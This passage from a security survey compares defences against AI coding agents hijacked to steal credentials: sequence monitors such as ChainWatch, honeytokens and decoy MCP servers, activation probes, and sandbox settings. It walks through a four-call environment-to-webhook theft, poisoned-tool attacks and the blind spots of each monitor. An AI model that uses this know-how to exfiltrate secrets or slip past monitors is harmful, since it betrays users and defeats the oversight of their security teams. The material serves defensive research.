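MCP-Guard has another chance to catch the attack at the fourth call, because one of its detectors compares outside addresses with an approved list. That could work well in a company whose agents contact only a few known services, but it would be a nuisance for a developer whose agent browses the web.

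No check in the table covers both attackers from the second call onward. For MCP attacks in general, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly estimates that no existing defence covers more than 34% of the threats it lists.

### When reading a secret is ordinary work

The main objection to judging each call alone is that reading the environment is often legitimate. If a developer asks an agent why an application can't connect to its database, the agent has good reason to check whether the password variable is set, and it may open the `.env` file to do so. An agent being used to steal credentials would make the same call and receive the same response.

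Frequent false alarms are worse for a per-call check than they first appear, because a session contains many calls. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and a harmless session has 50 of them, it will flag about 40% of harmless sessions. (This assumes that the errors are independent. If they cluster in a few sessions, the figure will be lower.)

Defenders reply that a call contains more information than whether it reads something sensitive. Its arguments can distinguish a private key from an SSH configuration file, or a `.env` file from a template. They may also show whether the agent asked for one named variable or all of them. The identity of the process helps too, because it is normal for an SSH program to open a private key but unusual for a coding agent's file reader to do so. Elastic's *First Time Python Accessed Sensitive Credential Files* (2026) applies this reasoning to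 Python programs, which the company says don't typically open such files. But the rule fires only the first time this happens on a machine, so it depends on a record of past behaviour.

The case for judging each call alone is convincing for private keys. The call's arguments identify the file, few agents need its contents, and a proxy can block the call with little disruption. The case is much weaker for environment variables and `.env` files, because a legitimate agent and a hijacked one can be the same program making an identical call. A check would need the user's request to tell them apart, and that request stays with the host application. Even the host can't tell them apart when the attacker is typing the requests.

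## The view that the order of calls gives the attack away

Sequence detection tries to catch credential theft by judging a session by the order of its calls. A hijacked agent may open the same `.env` file as a developer's agent, but it usually then sends the contents to an attacker instead of fixing the application.

Attackers can also split a harmful task so that no early step reveals it. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built chains of tool calls that looked harmless until the last call. The chains succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents.

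Network defenders dealt with multi-step attacks long before agents existed, and Narayan and colleagues cite a survey of 181 methods for detecting them. They adapt ChainWatch's statistical model from one that Holgado, Villagrá and Vázquez designed to predict an intruder's next stage from the alerts of intrusion detection software. That software had already picked out the suspicious events, whereas ChainWatch would analyse every call that passes through its proxy, and most of those calls are ordinary work.

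### From calls to stages

ChainWatch would label each call with one of six attack stages, using these signs:

| Stage | Signs the monitor would look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Listing the tools, calls with few arguments, trying many tools quickly |
| 2. Trust building | Harmless-looking calls of low sensitivity that stay within one server |
| 3. Injection | Instructions or XML tags in a tool's output, or output that doesn't match the tool's description |
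| 4. Escalation | A change from reading to writing, rising sensitivity, calls that reuse earlier output |
| 5. Lateral movement | Calls across servers, edits to the MCP configuration, starting other agents |
| 6. Exfiltration | A read followed by a network call, or a messaging tool that carries data |

ChainWatch has no stage for ordinary work. Harmless calls would presumably be labelled as trust building, because most honest sessions also show the signs of that stage. A single label is therefore weak evidence, and ChainWatch relies on the order of the labels.

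Tool calls vary too much in form for a statistical model to use them directly, so ChainWatch would first convert each one into 20 numbers. Five of these record whether the call reads, writes, executes, uses the network or changes a configuration, with a 1 for the type that applies and a 0 for each of the others. Another is a score for how sensitive the call's arguments look, which is higher for credentials and encoded text than for file paths.

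Four yes-or-no values record whether the call reads internal data, writes to an outside destination, reuses the output of an earlier call, or crosses from one server to another. Three numbers give the time since the previous call, the rate of recent calls, and the age of the session. The last seven describe the tool's output and definition. They record text that reads like a command, XML tags, a mismatch with the tool's description, an unusual volume of data, a changed tool definition, encoded data, and outside web addresses.

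These features describe the theft's second call poorly. A request for all environment variables need not contain a credential, a path or a web address, so its arguments could score low for sensitivity, while a request for a readme file might score higher because it contains a path. The secrets are in the response, but none of the seven output features is specific to credentials. Some might be triggered anyway, because API keys can resemble encoded text and database settings often include addresses. A feature that recognises common key formats would be an easy improvement.

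### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between states that an observer can't see. The observer has only indirect evidence of each state and has to infer the most likely path through them. In ChainWatch, the hidden states are the attack stages and the evidence is the 20 numbers for each call. Narayan and colleagues write the model as λ = (S, Σ, A, B, π), where:

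- S is the set of six stages.
- Σ is the set of possible observations, meaning every combination of values the 20 numbers can take.
- A is a table of transition probabilities. Its entry A(i, j) is the chance that a call at stage i leads to a call at stage j.
- B contains one distribution for each stage. B_j(v) is how probable the feature values v are for a call at stage j.
- π gives the chance that a session starts at each stage.

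For a session of T calls, with stages s₁ to s_T and feature values v₁ to v_T, the model multiplies these probabilities together:

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_T,\,v_1,\dots,v_T)=\pi(s_1)\,B_{s_1}(v_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}A(s_{t-1},s_t)\,B_{s_t}(v_t)$$

Each call after the first contributes two factors: the chance of moving to its stage from the previous stage, and how well its features fit that stage. The monitor would then choose the most probable sequence of stages. Holgado and colleagues did this with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best sequence without checking every possible one. ChainWatch's specification doesn't name an algorithm.

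Narayan and colleagues place three constraints on the transition matrix A. Moves to a later stage are more probable than moves back, jumps of more than two stages are unlikely, and moves back keep a small probability because attackers sometimes repeat themselves. They have not yet set the values, which they plan to estimate from labelled sessions with the Baum–Welch algorithm, a method for fitting a hidden Markov model to data. If the labels included the stage of every call, they could count the transitions instead.

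*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts unsafe behaviour by counting transitions between states in recorded agent runs. Each state is a set of a few yes-or-no facts that experts chose. In the household example, the recordings contain 184 transitions from the state in which the agent is in the kitchen and the stove is off. The stove comes on next in 31 of them, so the probability is 31/184, or about 17%. The method also adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition, so that a dangerous transition missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.

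ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. Its states are observable facts, so it doesn't have to infer a hidden stage. In tests with household agents, intervening by prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the usual task completion. The tests also covered driving agents, but not credential theft. To apply ProbGuard to theft, a defender would need facts such as "the agent has received a secret" and enough recordings of real sessions to count what happens next.

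### Ten calls and five rules

ChainWatch would apply five rules to the labels of the last ten calls:

| Rule | Pattern | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reconnaissance directly followed by access to sensitive data | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data in a session that uses two or more servers | Warning |
| R3 | A read at a late stage, followed within five steps by a network call carrying the data | Critical |
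| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A configuration change at stage 4 or later | Critical |

A warning flags the session for human review, and a critical alert also blocks the pending call. A suspicious label that matches no rule would produce only an information notice.

Narayan and colleagues chose a window of ten because, by their account, documented attacks take four to seven calls. Their two sources don't clearly support that range. The chains that Li and colleagues built contain two to six planned calls, and Brodt and colleagues counted stages, not calls. A window of ten would cover either range if the session contained only the attack's calls. But the user's own work continues in a hijacked session, and R3 would not apply if more than five ordinary calls came between a read and the transmission. Defenders can lengthen both limits, but the rules would then match more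 harmless combinations.

R3 is the most useful of the rules against credential theft because it checks for secrets being sent out. In Radosevich and Halloran's document experiment, for example, R3 should fire when Claude first tries to post the keys to Slack, two calls after reading them.

To apply R3, a monitor has to recognise that a call carries data from an earlier response, and the specification doesn't say how. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) gives one method for a different detector. It links two calls if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier call's response, or one of its first few longer words. It skips responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid chance matches. A full list of environment variables can easily be longer than that, so a defender concerned with credentials would do better to search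 for the secrets themselves.

R3 also requires a network call, and a call to the attacker's tool may not look like one. In Invariant Labs' poisoned-tool attack, the agent passed the private key to a tool described as adding two numbers. If the agent had read the key through a separate MCP server, ChainWatch might raise an R2 warning because two servers were involved, but it would let the call through. If the agent had read the key with a tool built into the host, the proxy would see only the addition call. A broader version of R3 could treat any call that carries a secret to another server as a transmission, regardless of the tool's description.

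### The four calls under the rules

Narayan and colleagues assign the call that lists the tools to stage 1, the environment and SSH configuration reads to stage 4, and the webhook post to stage 6. In their account, R1 fires at call 2, when reconnaissance leads directly to sensitive data, and R3 fires at call 4, when the agent tries to send the data out.

The paper leaves out R4, which by its own definition should also fire. Call 2 jumps three stages, from stage 1 to stage 4, and call 4 jumps two, from stage 4 to stage 6. In the paper's bank fraud scenario, R4 fires on a jump of two.

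The omission makes little practical difference. R1 has already raised a warning at call 2, and a second warning would add no independent evidence, because both rules depend on the same stage label. Neither warning would stop the response from returning the environment secrets, since a warning doesn't block anything.

An inconsistency in the WhatsApp scenario matters more. The paper reports a critical alert, but only R4 fires, and under the published rules R4 gives a warning. The monitor would therefore let through the call that redirects the user's messages.

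### The cost of skipping stages

ChainWatch's model makes jumps of more than two stages unlikely, but the four-call theft makes such a jump at its second call. The features of that call therefore have to be convincing enough to outweigh the low probability of the jump. How convincing depends on the transition probabilities, and because Narayan and colleagues publish none, the following values are only illustrative:

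| Transition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance to trust building (1 to 2) | 0.30 |
| Reconnaissance to escalation (1 to 4) | 0.02 |
| Trust building to escalation (2 to 4) | 0.15 |
| Escalation to escalation (4 to 4) | 0.40 |

Suppose the monitor has labelled call 1 as reconnaissance and must label call 2 as either trust building or escalation. It will choose escalation only if 0.02 × B₄(v₂) is greater than 0.30 × B₂(v₂), which means the features of call 2 must be more than 15 times as probable under escalation as under trust building.

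That is a demanding test for a call whose arguments may contain nothing sensitive. An environment read also stays within one server, as most trust-building calls do.

The third call helps if its features clearly indicate escalation, because the monitor can then compare two complete paths. The path through trust building has a transition probability of 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045, and the path that goes directly to escalation and stays there has 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. The evidence from call 3 is the same on both paths and cancels out. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 5.6, so the features of call 2 now need to favour escalation by only 5.6 to 1. Call 4 can't lower this figure, because both paths are at the same stage by call 3 and continue identically.

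If the features favour escalation by more than 15 to 1, R1 fires at call 2, as the paper describes. If they favour it by less than 5.6 to 1, the monitor labels the first three calls reconnaissance, trust building and escalation. R1 misses the attack because trust building comes between reconnaissance and the sensitive read. R4 fires instead, one call later, on the jump from stage 2 to stage 4. Between the two figures, the monitor would first label call 2 as trust building, but escalation would become the more likely label once it had processed call 3. R1 could then fire late, but only if the monitor revises earlier labels, which the specification doesn't cover.

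R3 should still fire at call 4 in all these cases, since call 3 is a late-stage read and call 4 sends its contents out. The low probability of the jump could therefore prevent the early warning but not the final block.

A defender could reduce the problem by assigning a higher probability to the move from reconnaissance to escalation. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.10 lowers the requirement at call 2 from 15 to 3. But an honest agent that lists its tools and then checks a database setting makes the same move, so the change would also produce more false alarms.

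The low probability that ChainWatch gives to skipped stages is also hard to justify from the work it extends. Brodt and colleagues write that attackers may skip stages, combine them or carry them out simultaneously, and they offer their kill chain as an aid to thinking about attacks, not as a rigid classification. The low probability turns that aid into an assumption about how attackers behave.

The model should fit hijacked sessions better. When planted text in a document leads the agent to read the environment, the monitor can label the document as injection (stage 3) and the read as escalation (stage 4), so the session moves up one stage. An attacker who commands the agent directly doesn't need an injection and can skip stage 3, so the model assigns this simpler attack a lower probability.

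### Five scenarios and no test data

ChainWatch is a design specification, and Narayan and colleagues have not tested it on data. They traced it on paper through five attack scenarios, using feature values they assigned for illustration. They also chose the stage labels, so it is unsurprising that the rules fire. The exercise shows that the design can describe these attacks, but not how often a working monitor would assign the right labels.

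All five scenarios are attacks, so the paper has no evidence about how the rules would treat legitimate sessions. However, Narayan and colleagues expect that R2 could flag legitimate work across several company services.

They explain that a proper test needs labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build towards an attack, and that no existing benchmark provides them. They plan to start with MCP-SafetyBench, a set of multi-turn attack tests. Zavrak points out that MCP-SafetyBench has test cases but no recorded call sequences suitable for training a detector, so someone would first have to run agents on it and record their calls.

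Some recorded sessions already existed when ChainWatch appeared in July 2026. Zavrak had used RAS-Eval, a collection of 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions in MCP's format. But its attackers falsify a tool's inputs or outputs rather than assemble a harmful task from permitted calls, so it would test only part of ChainWatch's design.

A closer match, AgentDrift, came two months later. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes and uses this dataset of 12,536 synthetic sessions with labels on individual steps. Some sessions are harmless, and others contain full, partial or delayed hijacks. Narayan and colleagues could use such data to estimate some of ChainWatch's probabilities, but they would first have to match the labels to their six stages.

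### Earlier detectors that read whole sessions

Narayan and colleagues say they reviewed the MCP security literature up to April 2026 and found no published defence against multi-step attacks made of individually harmless calls. That claim is too strong, because eight of the eleven works on session-reading detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited appeared before ChainWatch.

The clearest counterexample is *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025), published nine months earlier. It learns an agent's normal order of calls from the logs of a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. It arranges the tools in levels by which ones usually come before others, then splits past sessions into short recurring sequences. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs. TraceAegis then checks whether the sequences in a new session have appeared before and whether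 their conditions hold.

One of the test agents sends patients to hospital departments. It normally analyses a patient's symptoms before it contacts a department, so a session in which it contacts the department first has an abnormal order. If it analyses the symptoms first but then sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order is normal but the department doesn't match the symptom.

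With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 abnormal sessions of this agent. The published rates imply that it also flagged about 10 of 300 harmless ones. The calls came in a familiar order in 150 of the abnormal sessions, and TraceAegis caught 148 of these. Its success therefore depended on what the calls contained as well as on their order.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. Security staff planted instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such changes to the sequence, or 94.3%. Liu and colleagues don't report how many harmless sessions it flagged in this trial.

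Both agents follow a fairly fixed procedure, so an unusual order of calls is easy to spot. If the hospital agent suddenly printed its environment variables and posted them to a webhook, TraceAegis would probably flag the sequence as new. A coding agent's order of calls depends on the task, so a harmless session may well contain a sequence nobody has recorded. TraceAegis also analyses sessions after they run, so it wouldn't stop the theft, though it could help a company replace the stolen keys.

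*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is only a partial counterexample. It trains a small language model to read an agent's whole record and find the step where the agent first went wrong. The model looks for failed steps, wasted steps and a failure to stop when the task is finished or impossible. It doesn't look for attacks, and a competent credential thief might make no procedural mistakes. On test data with equal numbers of normal and faulty records, the model reached a precision of 82.9% and a recall (the share of faulty records it caught) of 82.5%, but it identified the exact step and what was wrong with it in only 54% of cases.

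Other earlier detectors looked for attacks more directly. SentinelAgent, from May 2025, uses a language model to supervise a graph of agents' actions. AlignmentCheck, which Meta released the same month, uses a language model to compare each new action with the user's request and flag any that serves another purpose. Because AlignmentCheck has the user's request, which ChainWatch's proxy lacks, it has some basis for telling apart two sessions with the same calls in the same order when only one user asked for them.

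ChainWatch's reference list includes another earlier detector, by Del Rosario, but Narayan and colleagues don't discuss it in their text. It looks for attack patterns over time in recorded agent sessions. Li and colleagues, whom Narayan and colleagues cite as evidence of the threat, also tested defences against it. One prompted the agent to summarise what the user had been trying to achieve across the whole conversation, and another prompted it to weigh the harms and benefits of each action before taking it. The second lowered the attack success rate by up to 28.8 percentage points at first, but much of the benefit disappeared when the attackers adapted.

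TraceAegis needs recordings of each agent's normal work and flags departures from it, whereas ChainWatch describes the attack and could in principle use the same description for every agent. That would suit coding agents, whose normal work is hard to define. But it would work only if attacks follow the six stages closely enough for the monitor to detect them, and the four-call theft skips trust building, injection and lateral movement.

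## The view that planted credentials are the surest alarm

A honeytoken is a fake credential that a defender plants so that its use reveals a thief. The defender doesn't need a record of an agent's normal work or a description of how attacks unfold. The credential opens nothing of value and no legitimate program relies on it, so anyone who tries it has probably been searching through someone else's secrets.

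Environment variables are hard to protect by checking calls, because an honest agent and a thief's agent may both print every variable. A false key planted among the variables avoids this problem, because only the thief has a reason to log in with it.

If no honest session uses a honeytoken, it causes no false alarms, so its alarm should have very high precision even when attacks are rare. High precision does not mean that the honeytoken would catch most thefts.

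### False keys, false tools and false servers

The simplest decoy is a false key. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser suggests creating a false Amazon key with Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst. The owner leaves the key in a backup file or in an extra profile in the real credentials file. If someone tries it on Amazon's services, the attempt appears in Thinkst's activity logs and Thinkst notifies the owner, which can take 2 to 30 minutes.

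A false key can also raise an alarm when someone opens it, if something records the access. *Context Bombs* (2026), from Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, describes false secrets that raise an alert on every read when stored in Amazon's service for credentials. On a developer's machine, the operating system would have to audit the decoy file, which wouldn't cover a false key in an environment variable. An alarm on opening comes earlier than an alarm on use, but it is a less certain sign of theft, because an agent doing legitimate work may also open the file while searching a project folder.

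HoneyMCP, an open-source package, adds fake "ghost tools", with names such as `list_cloud_secrets`, to the list of tools that a genuine server gives its clients. Every client receives this list, so listing the tools is not a sign of an attack, and the alarm goes off only when an agent calls a ghost tool. The package then returns invented credentials and records the call, its arguments and the earlier calls in the session. By default, it answers every later call in that session with an error, but it can instead let the session continue while the real tools return invented data.

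A false server needs only an entry in the file that tells an agent which MCP servers it can use. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* places one next to the real entries, roughly like this:

```json
{ "mcpServers": {
    "tickets": { "type": "http", "url": "<real server>" },
    "vault":   { "type": "http", "url": "<decoy>" } } }
```

The decoy's address leads to a small program that poses as a server for reading production secrets. It sends an alert when a client opens a connection, lists the tools or calls one. Even a request for the list is suspicious here, because nobody has an honest reason to contact the server. A call reveals more, because its arguments show what the attacker was after. The program can also hand out a fake Amazon key, which raises a second alarm if the attacker uses it.

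The owner's agent reads the same file, so it would set off the alarm in every session. To prevent this, Zeltser adds the decoy to Claude Code's list of disabled servers. The published code also expects the old MCP handshake. Under the July 2026 revision, a client may begin by querying what the server supports, and the code would return an error without sending an alert. A defender who copies the code should make a small change so that every request triggers an alert.

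### Decoys in the four-call theft

None of these decoys would raise an alert on the first call, which only lists the tools. A ghost tool might divert the attacker from the second call, which prints the environment, because a tool that appears to offer every cloud secret looks like a quicker route. If the attacker prints the environment anyway, they receive any honeytoken in it, but no alarm sounds yet. The SSH configuration that the third call reads could list a fake machine under the kind of host name Zeltser describes, which raises an alert when anyone looks it up. That alert would fire if the attacker tried to connect.

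The fourth call is the best chance to stop the theft. A proxy that has the honeytoken's exact text can search every outgoing call for it and block any that contain it. ChainWatch needs a way to recognise data from an earlier response, and matching the honeytoken's text is a simple one because the proxy doesn't have to trace which response the text came from.

Decoys can also work against a poisoned tool. In Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor, the agent sent the attacker its MCP configuration file as well as the user's SSH key. If that file had included a decoy server entry, the attacker would have triggered an alarm by trying to use the server. A ghost tool wouldn't have helped, because the attacker's instructions told the agent exactly which files to read.

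### Honeytokens in the model's context

An exact search misses a secret that the agent has encoded, so some researchers look for signs of theft inside the model. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) study agents whose context (the text the model works from) contains credentials next to untrusted material such as web pages. Their prototype adds honeytokens (false keys) to the context and keeps the real credentials in a separate store that the tools use, so the false keys don't interfere with legitimate work. To make the false keys convincing, they count how often each character follows another in real keys, add random noise to the counts so that no single key has much influence, and generate new keys from the result.

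They also give a formula for how much protection the honeytokens provide. Suppose the model can see m real credentials and k honeytokens, and a thief who can't tell them apart leaks one at random. The chance of detection is

$$\frac{k}{m+k}\,(1-\beta)$$

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked honeytoken. In their small test, the detector caught 99% of single leaked honeytokens. At that rate, one honeytoken among three real keys gives a 25% chance of catching the thief, and nine give 74%.

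The thief who makes four calls takes the whole environment, including any honeytokens. If the thief tries the keys in random order, they will use an average of m/(k+1) real keys before the first honeytoken, where m is the number of real keys and k is the number of honeytokens. With three real keys and one honeytoken, the average is 1.5. The alarm is then almost certain, but it may come after real damage.

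The second part of the prototype reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, before it produces any output. It takes them from the last quarter of the model's layers, near the end of the prompt, and measures how far they are from their usual values:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{(z_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here z_i is one activation, and μ_i and σ_i² are its mean and variance over 500 harmless prompts. The researchers also add a small constant to each variance. A small neural network turns the distances for the different layers into an alarm. On a seven-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. Four detectors that read the model's output scored between 0.73 and 0.90. Several encodings weakened those detectors but not the probe.

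The third part looks for secrets that leak a little at a time. After each turn, it estimates how many bits of information about the secrets the output revealed, adds this to a running total, and blocks the output once the total reaches 10 bits. The estimate for one turn can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so it can't block anything before the third turn. That is too late to stop an agent that prints its whole environment in one reply, and Chauhan and Revankar leave such leaks to the other two parts. In 50 conversations of 20 turns each, the running total caught 90% of slow leaks, while a honeytoken check caught 6%.

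They also tested the prototype on attacks that take a single turn:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honeytokens alone | 30% | 0% |
| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Whole prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

As their supporters would expect, the honeytokens flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts. But they missed 70% of the attacks, because a honeytoken can only catch an attack that touches it.

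These results are preliminary. Chauhan and Revankar wrote the 50 conversations themselves, and every one contained an attack, so the lack of false blocks doesn't show whether the monitor would block a harmless conversation. Like MindGuard, the probe requires access to the model's internals.

The prototype's most serious limit for credential harvesting is that it doesn't cover secrets in tool-call arguments. In the four-call theft, the secrets leave in the arguments of the webhook call, so the published detection rates don't apply to that theft. The researchers recommend checking tool-call arguments for honeytokens before each call goes out, as the proxy described above would do, but they haven't tested this.

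### Why InferD caught nobody using a false key

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran a honeypot (a decoy system built to attract attackers) on the public internet for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitated AI services, including an MCP server, and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, but nobody used a honeytoken (a planted credential).

We can't tell from this result whether thieves would ignore false keys, see through them or use them, because InferD answers every request with a prewritten response and executes nothing. It captured a credential-harvesting program, for example, but never ran it, so the program couldn't have collected a planted key. The researchers also hadn't spread honeytokens in places where thieves gather leaked keys. They rightly describe the zero as "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world". A useful test would need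 false keys that thieves could steal.

### How often attacking agents take the bait

Controlled trials give better evidence. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, had agents try to export records from a mock web service that leaked its real key on a debugging page. In two sessions, Ghifiardi also placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a false key. The agent touched none of them, took the leaked key and exported the records within six calls. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a false one, and agents used the false key in 19 of 20 sessions.

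The models were small (fewer than ten billion parameters), and the second test's instructions told the agents which pages to look at. Still, the results suggest that a decoy should be where the thief will look anyway. Zeltser gives two places for a false Amazon key, an extra profile inside the real credentials file and a backup file. The extra profile is probably better, because a thief who takes the real keys will take the false one too. However, that thief could succeed using only the real keys, which Ghifiardi's agents couldn't do once the leak was gone.

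Tracebit (2026) ran ten larger models against an Amazon cloud account 951 times. The models took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. Tracebit's *Webinar* (2026) reports that a decoy raised an alert first in 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account. The alert came a median of eight minutes before the attacker's first critical action.

Tracebit sells these decoys, and its tests probably favor them. In its later trial, the account held about 300 resources, and Tracebit told each agent to explore it fully and cause as much impact as possible without destroying anything. An agent that explores everything will eventually reach a decoy, but a thief who makes four calls to well-known places explores very little. The 95.9% therefore shouldn't be read as a detection rate for credential harvesting.

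Attackers may also recognise decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent, unlike a fixed script, can weigh signs of deception and drop a suspicious target. Zeltser recommends that defenders facing sophisticated attackers host their own tokens, because researchers have catalogued features that identify Thinkst's. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

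Suspicion can also slow an attacker down. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* reports that the rate of full compromise fell from 20% to 3% when the company warned its attacking agents that they might be deceived. *Rouxii* (2026) describes a similar effect in a study of 130 professional human attackers, who made less progress after such a warning even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

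### When the owner's agent takes the bait

Honeytokens are a reliable alarm only if honest users leave them alone, and agents don't always do so. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway, used the "leaked" key it found there instead, and lost its access as a suspected attacker. In another test, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the false key and didn't use it. Two runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an honest agent can use a false key for no good reason.

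False tools carry a similar risk. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) tested whether agents would choose planted tools that they should have avoided, and frontier models did so about 8% of the time on average. To expose poor reasoning, some of the descriptions exaggerated what the tools could do, so the rate for an ordinary decoy could be lower. But HoneyMCP's developers also write tempting descriptions, with words such as "admin" and "bypass". In their demonstration, Claude lists the available tools, including the ghost tools, and the "attack" is a user asking it to run one, which a curious employee might also do.

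Tracebit acknowledges that a company's approved coding agents will eventually trigger its decoys, and it calls those alerts noise. Its product steers approved agents away from decoys and labels any remaining alerts as coming from an approved or unapproved agent. The labels help a company find an intruder's agent, but a security team that ignores "approved" alerts may miss credential theft by an approved agent hijacked through prompt injection.

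False alarms set off by legitimate agents can still be useful. *Honeypots for AI Agents* suggests using them to see what those agents try to access and to set their permissions accordingly.

### When the alarm comes after the theft

A honeytoken that triggers an alert when used can't prevent the theft itself. The thief may wait weeks, sell the keys, or use only the real ones. Even a prompt alert may leave little time to respond. Cox (2026), in Tracebit's *Context bombs*, calls the eight-minute lead "uncomfortably short", and the 2-to-30-minute delay on Thinkst's Amazon alerts could use up most or all of it.

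In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), seven models attacked an account that contained ordinary decoys. They reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs, because an ordinary decoy raises an alert but doesn't stop the agent. Tracebit then added nine traps to mislead the attackers, including a false security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Only 13 of 70 runs succeeded against all nine. OpenAI's Astra had eight of the 13 successes, in ten attempts, and Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

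An automatic response can shorten the delay. On a cloud server, Ghifiardi connected a decoy login page to a gateway that cut off any client that used the page. The gateway refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This protects the service behind the gateway, but someone still has to replace any keys the attacker has already copied, which is easier if each honeytoken appears in only one place. Tracebit's *Let your agent execute your deception strategy* describes keeping a record of where each decoy is, so that an alert shows which store leaked.

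Ghifiardi also measured how much of the protection came from the honeytoken, a false key planted on the debugging page. Agents exported the records in all 20 sessions when the page held the real key. They never succeeded when it held the false one, or when Ghifiardi removed the page and planted nothing. Taking away the real key was therefore enough to prevent the theft, but the honeytoken also identified the attacker in 19 sessions, which removing the page couldn't do.

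## The view that agents should hold no secrets worth reading

Supporters of prevention would remove real keys from the agent's machine, as Ghifiardi did from the debugging page. If reading the environment returns nothing an attacker can use, it matters much less whether a monitor flags the read as malicious.

Prevention also removes the need to judge why an agent opened a file. A rule that no agent may open the `.ssh` folder applies whether or not the agent has been hijacked.

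### What two sandboxes allow by default

To prevent credential theft, a sandbox should keep the agent from reading key files and from sending data to unknown addresses. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that neither limit is enough alone. An agent with open network access could send out SSH keys, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access.

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has one. Documentation from mid-2026 gives these defaults for commands that run on the user's own machine:

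| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No, the user enables it | Yes |
| What commands can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | Files across the user's computer |
| Where commands can write | The project folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | Approved domains, with a prompt for new ones | Off |
| MCP servers inside the sandbox | No | No |

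Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* reports an OpenAI engineer's explanation that the Codex sandbox's workspace limit applies to writing. Codex's default, like Claude Code's, therefore leaves private keys readable. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes files outside the workspace sound unreadable, because it describes the sandbox as limiting what the agent can "touch", typically to the workspace.

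Users can change this. Claude Code lets them deny access to the home folder and then allow access to the project folder again. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that can deny reads of `.ssh` and of every file ending in `.env`, while still letting the agent edit the rest of the project.

Some details of the two products matter more than their defaults suggest:

- Claude Code has a mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking the user. With the default read access, a command that opened a private key could run without a prompt.
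- Codex can send approval requests to a second agent, which looks for credential probing among other things. It reviews only actions that need approval, so it would not review a file read that the sandbox already permits.
- Claude Code's built-in file reader is outside the sandbox. A denial in the permission rules covers both the reader and sandboxed commands, but a denial in the sandbox settings alone doesn't cover the reader.
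- If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user has chosen to make this an error. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits.

The network limit also has exceptions. Anthropic claims on its page that a hijacked agent can't send data to an attacker's server, but its own list of limitations qualifies this. Claude Code's proxy checks the destination's name but not the encrypted contents, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can let stolen data out.

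MCP servers need separate treatment because they don't run as sandboxed commands. Anthropic advises users who want a single boundary to run the whole Claude Code process, including its MCP servers, inside a sandbox or container.

### Agents need some access to be useful

One objection is that a locked-down agent can't do its job. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* recommends settings that restrict the agent but still have to leave openings for ordinary work. They deny reads of the home folder, but they run all `git` and `glab` commands outside the sandbox, presumably because those programs need the user's credentials. They also allow connections to every local socket (a channel between programs on the same machine), although Anthropic warns that some sockets give access to powerful system services.

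Much of that work doesn't require the agent to know a secret's value, though. An agent debugging a failed database connection can check whether the password variable is set without printing its value. It can run tests with a password that opens only a test database.

Codex's cloud version is stricter. It makes secrets available while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts work. The drawback is that the agent can't run tests that need them.

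### Taking secrets out of the environment

Denying access to files doesn't protect environment variables, so the host has to remove the secret ones before it runs a command. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, sets out how Codex does this:

1. Codex starts with all of its own variables, a minimal set, or none.
2. It removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, unless the user has turned this filter off.
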